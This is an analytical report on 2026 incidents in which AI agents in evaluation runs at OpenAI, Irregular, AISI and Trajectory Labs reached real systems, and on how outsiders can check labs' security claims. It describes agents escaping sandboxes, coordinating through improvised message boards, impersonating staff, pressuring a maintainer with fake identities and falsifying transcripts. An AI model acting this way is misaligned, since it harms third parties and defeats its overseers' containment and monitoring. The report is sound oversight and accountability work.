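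According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. In August, by contrast, OpenAI commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of the investigators' draft, and they made changes in response. METR's May report also covered four companies, so it could show that misbehaviour was common, which a study of one incident could not. It appeared about two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, which makes it harder for those companies to say that escapes from sandboxes were unforeseeable. Secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that METR did not claim that current agents could take over a company. METR planned to repeat the exercise.

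METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October, was a pilot for a closer form of access. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system and estimated that 75–94% of the relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring.

Each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers had deeper access than the Hugging Face team, but the public learned less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency next time.

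METR's review at Anthropic was under way by early October, when *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that METR was investigating the Claude incidents. A review limited to Claude's behaviour would repeat the main weakness of the OpenAI review. The open network connection came from the contractor Irregular, so the investigators would also need Irregular's settings and its messages with Anthropic to establish who should have checked those settings.

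### The September promises of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could follow a model's development and the decisions about it, whereas a conventional reviewer arrives shortly before release or after something has gone wrong. On 29 September both companies also joined a voluntary White House accord that provides for independent external auditors.

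Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

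OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. The terms in the table come mainly from Mother Jones and from the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak with |
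| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader review of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

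ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI post that describes the access as covering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than Altman promised. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. The company calls this a first phase and says it designed the rules, with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Confidentiality is a real commercial concern because evaluators who see several developers' secrets could carry them to a rival.

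The agreements improve on the August terms in some respects. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

thezvi's commentary welcomes the work but identifies a more serious omission, which is that none of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who studies the models or the monitoring software could entirely miss a decision like the one on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue. To find it, somebody would need to read the incident records and speak freely with the staff on call.

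OpenAI staff may be less willing to speak after October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest.

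## Why practice departed from the stated design

No outsider has examined why people at the AI companies made the decisions that led to the break-ins. METR (2026) agreed to leave OpenAI's own investigation and repairs out of its review. OpenAI limited its August report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaving models in training and tests. Anyone looking for causes therefore has to rely on the testers' admissions, the order of events and comparisons between cases.

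Two cases from outside the large AI companies help explain why practice departed from the stated design. AISI is a government body, and Trajectory Labs is an AI safety company that tests other developers' models. Neither had a model of its own to release, but agents in both of their tests targeted real people or systems.

### AISI's runs of July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models practise attacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

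The agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. An agent also sent malicious files to real people, and one left public instructions that later agents found and used.

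AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. They occurred in 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them, with the developers' filters switched off. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox. A faulty barrier therefore cannot explain this case, although faulty barriers mattered a great deal at OpenAI and Irregular.

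Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible factors. AISI's public summary mentions the open connection, the disabled filters, and the lack of both monitoring built for the test and any instruction against using the internet in this way. Errors in some prompts also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. These errors are only part of the explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

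Anthropic's later analysis attributes more of the problem to the model. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company's revised diagnosis in August added two alignment problems to the operational failure and covers four Claude incidents, apparently the three with Irregular and the one at AISI. But the operational failure, which was wrongly telling Claude that it was offline during a test, occurred only with Irregular. If the diagnosis also holds for AISI's runs, the causes there must be the model's own faults and the settings AISI chose. Anthropic was still investigating the AISI case at the end of August.

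### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs tested whether agents given an impossible task would take unauthorised actions, as a study of alignment rather than hacking ability. It told the agents to fetch the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems did not exist, and Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

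On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

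The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy, found the address of the real server and connected to it. Blocking the addresses they used, and then all direct connections, did not stop them from reaching the site's content. Agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, about two months after OpenAI publicly described its own agents doing the same.

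Epoch AI took part in further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month and says the agents reached no private data. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the company has admitted that it lacked Epoch's prior permission and had too few protections. It now recommends isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking.

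### Threat models that lagged behind the models

AISI admits most plainly that its threat model was out of date. It was still relying on a judgment about internet access that it had made for weaker models.

OpenAI made a similar admission less directly, writing that its controls had reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It also advised other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. OpenAI seems to have built its own test platform on much the same assumption, since supposedly separate runs shared a server and a login. Sharing them would be reasonable if each agent worked alone and gave up when it got stuck.

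The evidence for this explanation is good in both cases, but the explanation is incomplete for OpenAI. The company had warned in 2025 that a capable model might get past its sandbox, so some people there had foreseen the danger. OpenAI has not said whether the warning never reached the people who designed the platform, or whether they considered it and chose the more convenient arrangement.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She argues that the agents will be much more capable in six months and will search for any remaining holes if their motives stay the same. On this view, testers need to revise their threat models with nearly every new model and also change what the models are trying to do.

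Her argument applies best to OpenAI, whose agents defeated real barriers. Agents already had a working internet connection in Irregular's tests, at AISI and, at first, in Trajectory Labs' experiment. Irregular's connection was open by mistake, and a better estimate of the models' abilities would not have revealed the mistake.

### Protections that customers had and tests lacked

OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their products would have flagged or blocked what the models did. Both companies had switched those safeguards off on purpose.

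There is reason to doubt that customer safeguards alone would have stopped the July incidents. Trajectory Labs is one of the few cases that test this, because it left on the safeguards built into the model's commercial interface, according to TecnoAndroid. The agents still tried to break into Epoch's database and impersonated Epoch's staff. This evidence is limited, because one company's filters are a poor guide to another's and the agents had an unusual order never to give up. The filters may also have blocked worse attempts.

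Switching the filters off was defensible, but the testers should have replaced them with software that could monitor each run and end it. This would have had little effect on the measurement of the models' hacking ability. AISI had only general security monitoring, which detected the traffic afterwards. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' coding work.

### Plans treated as facts

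Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, distinguishes between work as imagined and work as done. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he argues that designers and managers picture work in a simplified form, while the people who do it constantly adjust to missing tools, interruptions and conflicting demands. These adjustments usually make the work succeed, but the same kind of adjustment occasionally leads to an accident. An investigator who looks only at the written procedure will misunderstand both the successes and the accidents.

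Telling Claude that it had no internet access is an example of "work as imagined", since the statement apparently described Irregular's plan rather than the actual machine.

Hollnagel's idea fits the people doing the work less well. He argues that practice departs from design because people on the spot know the real conditions and adapt to them. Anthropic says nobody at either company knew the connection was open, so nobody was adapting to it. Hollnagel would advise managers to find out how their staff work, but interviews would have reinforced the mistake because the staff believed the network was closed.

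The evidence that people mistook the planned design for the actual setup is strong in Irregular's tests. It is also fairly strong for the escape of OpenAI's model on 20 September, when the company's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The evidence is weaker for the July intrusion, where it rests mainly on OpenAI's apparent failure to test the rebuilt package server.

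This kind of error can occur even when experts have reviewed the design and the institution has no product to launch. For a later range called Zero Energy, AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that a misconfigured router still let the models reach protected parts of the simulated network without first breaking into its outer machines. The error let the models skip part of the test but did not let them out of the range.

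### Responsibility split between teams and companies

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That made it hard to assign the incident to anyone. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training). OpenAI has promised to define who responds and who may pause or restart the work, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

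OpenAI's agents also used an abandoned German wiki as a second message board. According to the outside researchers' own account, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the agents had a timed task that involved looking things up online, and were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They used the wiki to exchange answers and ways round their restrictions. Import AI (2026) dates the incident to mid-June and reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it.

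The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI employees found out about the wiki and intervened, because the agents' activity fell sharply a day later. If so, OpenAI dealt with one improvised message board within a day, while another, on its package server, stayed in use until July. That would suggest staff were willing to act when they saw a problem as theirs. However, the researchers had only the public posts, and the activity may have fallen because the task ended.

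There is good evidence that splitting responsibility between the contractor and the developer let the open connection in Irregular's tests go unchecked. But OpenAI's July test, AISI's runs and Trajectory Labs' experiment all went wrong without a contractor like Irregular, so outsourcing is at most one way such a failure can happen. Outsourcing mattered mainly because it spread a single error to four developers.

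AISI shows no sign of a split of either kind. Its security team raised the alarm, and the people running the test were reading the agent's record within minutes. AISI had only 122 runs to manage, which probably made this much easier than it would have been at OpenAI.

### Formal policy and the restart of 7 July

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules and offices because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. The rules bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Following them strictly could hinder the work, so organisations loosen the link between the rules and what people do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

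OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July looks like a case of decoupling. The company had a published framework, a Safety Advisory Group with an urgent procedure, and a board committee for safety and security. It doesn't mention any of them in its account of the restart, though it says its established governance process reviewed the investigation and the repairs that followed. The formal bodies may have focused on dangerous capabilities and releases, while operational staff decided whether a test could run.

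This reading has two difficulties. Meyer and Rowan described rules that organisations profess but avoid applying, but OpenAI's frameworks had almost nothing about restarting a test, so the staff had no rule to avoid. Their theory also works best where quality is hard to judge, as in schools, because inspection there may only create doubt, but it is comparatively easy to test whether an agent can reach the internet.

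OpenAI's safety commitments were also at least partly sincere. In late August it was still pausing some work and delaying the release of Astra, its next major model, while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These measures were costly, although OpenAI took them only after the intrusion had become public.

### The wish for realistic tests

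AISI is the only tester here that clearly says it opened the network to make its tests realistic. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have restricted the hacking tests but chose not to. It now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

Realism explains much less at OpenAI, which ran ExploitGym on its own platform. A ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews quotes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped develop the benchmark, as saying that the tests are meant to run with "tightly restricted network access". Convenience seems the better explanation, since the task designers did not think a wider connection was necessary.

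Irregular's wish to make its tests realistic may have led it to choose a plausible company name that matched a real one. That wish does not explain the open connection, which nobody wanted in those tests. Trajectory Labs found that imitating a real website also has limits, because some of its agents recognised the copy of Epoch's website and looked for the original.

### Accepting one departure after another

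In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed, and all seven crew members died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. The damage was not part of the design, but each time the engineers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and carried on, which made the next such decision easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved mostly believed they were following the rules.

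Her idea helps explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June. Models in hacking tests scan networks all the time and often solve a task by a route their testers did not expect. Someone who sees this every week may well regard agents on a package server as only a small step beyond normal behavior.

The fit with Vaughan's pattern is poor in other ways. NASA's engineers watched the problem develop over several years and recorded their reasons for accepting it. At OpenAI, only about a month separated the first known sighting of agents online from the decision of 27 June. Different people were probably involved, and there is no evidence that the June responders knew what a team had seen in May. If they didn't know, they could not have grown used to it. AISI is closer to Vaughan's pattern, because it had accepted open internet access for earlier models and kept the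 practice as the models improved.

### Whether the signals only look clear in hindsight

Vaughan also gives the best objection to lists of missed warnings. She found that many signals at NASA looked mixed, weak or routine when they arrived and formed a clear pattern only after the accident. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the few alerts that mattered and forget the others that staff were right to ignore.

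OpenAI's chronology does not give outsiders enough information to judge the decision of 27 June properly. They would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI had received that spring and how many had been harmless, and OpenAI has not published these figures. The figures matter less after the responders established that agents were using the server to reach other machines.

Later events weaken the objection further. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, but agents in AISI's tests were still acting against real people and organisations through an open connection between 25 and 28 July. AISI had only four days to change an established practice, but Trajectory Labs had about three months. It had OpenAI's public account of persistent agents, impossible tasks and improvised message boards, and it still gave agents an impossible task and an open connection. Testers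 made similar choices even after a clear warning, so faint signals cannot be the main reason for these failures.

AISI responded quickly in July partly because of the same warning. Its staff had just read about agents attacking another organisation, so they knew what an odd alert might mean. OpenAI's responders had no such example in June.

### Time pressure

The only direct testimony comes from Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, who named time pressure as one cause of the incidents. His firm described a turnaround of two or three days, which would leave little time to check settings and suggests that the developers' release schedules determined how fast it had to work. But both statements come from a company that is defending its conduct and has a reason to blame haste rather than carelessness. No developer has confirmed that its deadlines prevented a check.

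OpenAI's reasons for departing from its stated design can only be inferred from the restart on 7 July, two days after it found that agents controlled the package server. OpenAI gives no reason for the date, and no staff testimony about it appears to be public.

Explanations other than a deadline fit the restart at least as well. The responders thought they had repaired the flaw, which would have been reason enough to resume work. The main model under test was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. But the same tests also covered GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models was online by 9 July, which suggests a deadline but does not establish one.

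After 20 July, when OpenAI understood how serious the problem was, it kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically let even lower-risk hacking tests resume. The pause earlier that month may therefore have been short because the problem had seemed small.

A quick restart is also poor evidence of a commercial deadline, because Trajectory Labs restarted quickly and had no model to launch. Its agents reached Epoch's live site on 20 October. By 23 October it was testing again, with a barrier that failed the same day. Three days later it began another round, this time with Epoch's agreement.

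### What remains of the commercial explanation

AISI and Trajectory Labs, which had no product to sell, were no more reliable than the companies at keeping their agents away from strangers' systems, so commercial pressure was evidently not the main cause of these mistakes.

Everyone who tests agents faces some of these difficulties. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars per agent. Setting up and maintaining the test systems also takes a great deal of engineering, and evaluators are struggling to inspect the huge number of transcripts. A public institute with a fixed budget has as much reason as a company to economise on monitoring.

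But the comparison with AISI does not exonerate the companies. AISI is not independent of industry practice, since it defended its settings as common in frontier AI evaluations. It also aims to find risks before models are released, so a developer's launch date may set its timetable too. Two organisations can also leave a network open for different reasons.

The evidence that commercial pressure explains the departures is strongest where Irregular's clients wanted results within days. Elsewhere it is mostly general. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes a remark that the heads of three leading developers are "very competitive" and want to get there first. This is useful background, but it does not link competition to any decision about a test.

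Vaughan's work suggests why direct evidence might be scarce. She rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule. In her account, pressure to launch had become part of ordinary judgment, so people could act on it without noticing. The same could be true at OpenAI or Google, but an explanation that predicts no visible evidence is hard to test. On current evidence, commercial pressure probably made some tests faster and more numerous, but it is a poor explanation of why the test networks were open.

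### The causes compared

In all four cases in the table, agents had a task that they could not finish, or believed they could not finish, in the intended way. OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had ever solved, some Claude agents could not reach their simulated target, some of AISI's agents had faulty prompts, and Trajectory Labs made its task impossible on purpose. This helps to explain why the agents looked for another route, but not why one was available.

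In the table, "admitted" means a tester has named the cause or disclosed the facts that establish it. "Likely" means the facts suggest the cause, but no tester has admitted it.

| Cause | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Tests with Irregular, from April | AISI, July | Trajectory Labs, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model behind the models' abilities | Admitted | Does not explain the open connection | Admitted | Likely |
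| Customer protections absent | Admitted | Admitted by Anthropic | Admitted | No; safeguards were on |
| Plan treated as fact | Likely | Likely, with strong evidence | No; the connection was deliberate | Likely on 23 October |
| Responsibility split between security and alignment teams | Admitted in part | Unclear; the known split was between companies | No sign of it | Unclear |
| Reliance on a contractor | No | Admitted | No | No sign of it |
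| Wish for realism | Weak; convenience fits better | Does not explain the open connection | Admitted | Unclear |
| Time pressure | Weak inference from the restart | Stated by Irregular's chief executive | No evidence | No evidence |
| Task that agents could not finish as intended | Admitted | Admitted by Anthropic for some runs | Admitted for some runs | Admitted; deliberate |

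## How an outsider can check a company's security claim

Most people who rely on a company's description of its tests will never see the test machines. They can still learn a good deal from public documents if they are strict about what the company claimed and what each source was in a position to know. One workable method has five steps:

1. Copy out the exact claim, with its author and date.
2. Decide what evidence would contradict it, before looking at any.
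3. List the people and organisations that could have observed such evidence.
4. Ask what each of them was prevented from seeing or saying.
5. State a conclusion together with its uncertainty.

The date matters because companies revise their texts. METR's *Published company policies* collects the older versions of safety frameworks, including nine of Anthropic's since September 2023. Companies also edit web posts in place, so it helps to save a copy. A reader can also use the date of a promise to work out when to check it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic promised to release a redacted transcript of the PyPI attack "within the next week", so anyone could check on 6 August.

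Deciding in advance what evidence would contradict a security claim stops people from changing what a word like "isolated" means afterwards. Otherwise, after any escape, a defender can argue that the environment was isolated until the model broke out, and a critic can argue that the escape proves it never was.

### Were OpenAI's tests "highly isolated"?

When OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, it wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment" and that the network let the models only install packages through an internal server. A week later it added the narrower claim that the ExploitGym environment gave the models no "direct Internet access". In its August report, OpenAI conceded that this restriction "proved insufficient". The 21 July wording is the one to test because it is the strongest and the public read it first.

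Since 20 July, OpenAI had been blocking all runs of ExploitGym, and it had also cut off its research containers' outgoing connections. The present tense therefore can't describe the day of publication and must refer to the weeks before it.

The sentence contains three assertions, and different evidence would contradict each:

- **The containers had no direct internet connection.** A log of a container contacting an outside address without going through another machine would contradict this.
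- **They could use the network only to install packages.** This would be false if OpenAI's settings let agents use the network for anything else.
- **The environment was highly isolated.** This is vaguer. In a post that accompanied the August report, OpenAI describes all its sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers", so "highly" has to mean something more. A fair test is whether one run could affect another run, or a system outside the test, without breaking anything. By this standard a zero-day alone is not a contradiction, since a good barrier can have an unknown flaw.

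OpenAI holds the network settings and logs. Hugging Face saw the traffic that reached its servers, and JFrog could examine its own software, the Artifactory package server. Modal, a cloud company, could examine its own platform, where agents took over a customer's program and used it as a base. METR and Redwood Research read transcripts, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate.

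All the outsiders had a limited view. Hugging Face couldn't see the containers behind OpenAI's package server. JFrog can confirm that a flaw existed, but not which containers could reach the server. METR and Redwood agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their review. CrowdStrike probably saw more, but OpenAI says the firm was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and companies usually keep such work confidential. OpenAI is therefore still the main source on its own settings. It has a reason to describe them favourably, so its embarrassing admissions are more credible than its reassurances.

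The evidence supports the claim about direct access, but only for OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI's controls blocked a direct attempt on 9 July, and the server name that Hugging Face found is consistent with an indirect route. If "our benchmarks" included tests that contractors ran, the claim was probably false, because Irregular's test environment had an open connection. OpenAI learned of that connection on 29 July.

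The claim about packages fails, because OpenAI admits that agents also used the shared login to leave each other messages.

That admission also contradicts the phrase "highly isolated", because separate runs could influence each other using permissions OpenAI had given them. Two details in the August report weaken the claim further. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the barrier between the model's code and the machine had failed as well as the network barrier. In the first hours of 20 July, the day before OpenAI published the phrase, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

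A careful outsider would conclude that OpenAI's ExploitGym containers very likely had no direct internet connection in July, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and that they could almost certainly do more on the network than install packages. The phrase "highly isolated" was therefore misleading when OpenAI published it, and some OpenAI staff knew enough to see that. The public evidence does not establish deliberate deception, because it doesn't show whether the people who wrote the sentence knew about the message board. Internal messages about the draft could change that conclusion, and California's lawsuit may make them public.

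### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | Design, settings and internal dates; admissions that hurt the company | The company chooses what to include |
| Victim's logs | That an intrusion happened, when, and what the intruder touched | They cover only the victim's side, and only what the victim recorded |
| Software maker's vulnerability notice | That a flaw existed, and when it became public | It doesn't identify who used the flaw or why they could reach the software |
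| Outside review | Findings from people with less at stake | The agreed terms may exclude the decisive question |
| Court filing | Dated, specific allegations and, later, sworn evidence | A complaint gives one side's case; a settlement can keep the evidence private |
| Report to a regulator | That the company recognised an incident, and when | The contents are often secret, and many incidents fall below the legal threshold |
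| Staff account | What people knew, said and decided | The person may have seen only a part, or may have a grievance |
| Safety rating | How firm and complete a company's published promises are | Readers may take it for a measure of practice |

Comparing a company's early account with its later one is free and often reveals something new. In July, directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would have concluded that OpenAI had detected that attack, but the alarm described in its August report was about attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

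A victim's logs are valuable mainly because the company under suspicion doesn't control them. They can also prompt questions that nobody would otherwise have thought to ask. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's records show that the agents first ran a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed full control of the Modal customer's program to 11:34, about seven and a half hours later. The two companies may mean different machines, or one may have more complete records.

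Victims also have reputations to protect. OpenAI quotes Modal as confirming that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". This can be true even though agents took over a program that one of Modal's customers was running on the platform, because the customer had let anyone access the program without a password.

Software makers and researchers list known flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. The date a flaw entered the catalogue is the most useful detail to check. A date after the attack supports a company's claim that it faced a zero-day, while an earlier date means the company had a chance to install a fix. The operating-system flaw that agents used on 19 July was already in the catalogue.

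An outsider can easily match the wrong flaw to an incident, though. OpenAI's report lists CVE-2026-66384, a weakness in Artifactory that agents began exploiting on 9 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but someone who found the CVE entry might well assume the agents got in that way.

A model may be able to alter the records made during its test. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The two statements may concern different records or different kinds of tampering, but neither source reconciles them. Until someone does, network logs kept on a machine the agents could not reach are better evidence than transcripts.

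### What the safety ratings score

Two widely used ratings, from the nonprofits SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, mostly score documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and deliberately ignored system cards, research papers and internal practice. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%.

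On its website, SaferAI says it rates companies' "risk management practices", in a passage that beSpacific reposted in *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* A reader could easily conclude that SaferAI had observed those practices.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their example is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card after committing in its framework to share test results. They also score whether a framework describes a process, without judging how good the process is. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not describe the versions in force when Claude broke into real companies in 2026.

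Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Its summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The index also lists SaferAI's work as a ranking of public safety frameworks, last updated in July 2026, so SaferAI's newer scores appear to have the same limit as the older ones.

The index contains some observed behaviour, because it uses outside benchmarks that measure how models respond to harmful requests and similar tests. But a model can do well on these benchmarks even if the company selling it runs a badly built test network. The rest of the evidence comes from public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. The Institute writes that its Risk Assessment grades focus on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", but its reviewers learned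 about those assessments largely from the companies. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, eight days after agents had reached the internet from OpenAI's research containers, but its reviewers had no way of knowing this had happened. The ranking may have been fair for what it measured, but a company that runs more dangerous tests also needs better containment, and the index did not measure how well companies contained those tests.

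The ratings are still useful for the first step of the method. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so a reader can quickly find what a company promised on a subject. It also marks companies down for phrases such as "we may consider", which helps readers separate commitments from intentions. The ratings can disagree because they score different things. For example, SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute puts Meta well behind.

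### Accounts from staff

Employees can answer questions that documents often leave open, such as whether anyone objected to restarting a test, but their accounts are much more useful if they saw the events themselves. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that a former Anthropic researcher said the leading companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That statement is not evidence of how any company configured a test, though it may be an honest account of what people at these companies believe. An engineer who was on call at OpenAI on 27 June would be a far better source on that day's decision.

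An outsider can check any such account by asking whether the person worked on the system at the time, whether he or she can point to a dated message or an incident record, and whether a second person independently confirms the story. The claim that Meta's model changed its victim's systems has so far met none of these tests in public. It could still be true, since a reporter may know more about a source than the article includes.

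When employees could lose their jobs by speaking out, their silence is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October also gave its staff a reason to be careful about speaking out.

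### How many runs an auditor would have to read

Suppose an auditor wants to check Anthropic's tests by reading transcripts chosen at random. Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or 1 in 23,501. If the auditor draws a fraction *f* of the runs, each affected run has a chance of 1 − *f* of being left out. The chance of leaving out all six is about (1 − *f*)^6, so the chance of including at least one is

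1 − (1 − *f*)^6

For a sample of 1,000 runs, *f* is about 0.007 and the chance is about 4%. With 10,000 runs, the chance rises to about 36%. The auditor would need to read about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance. At ten minutes per transcript, that would take roughly 9,200 hours, more than four years' work for one person.

Even a sample of 55,400 runs has only about a 13% chance of including at least one affected run from each of the three incidents. Four of the six affected runs belonged to one incident, so the auditor could easily find that incident and miss the other two. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise an affected run on reading it, which is not certain when every transcript describes an attack.

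A targeted search does better because it covers every run. Software searches for a trace that affected runs tend to leave, such as a connection to an outside address or an upload to a public registry, and people read only the runs it flags. Even if the software has a 50% chance of missing each affected run, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.5^6) of finding at least one of the six, assuming the misses are independent. Anthropic's own search identified all three incidents the day after it began.

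But a targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for. If some models got out by a route that left a different trace, the software could have missed all of those runs. The count of six is therefore a minimum. If the search caught half of the affected runs, the true number would be about 12, and if it caught a quarter, about 24.

An auditor can check the software's screening by reading a random sample of the runs it cleared. Even if all 1,000 runs in a sample are harmless, the true rate of harmful runs among those cleared could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 141,000 runs, that would allow for about 420 missed cases.

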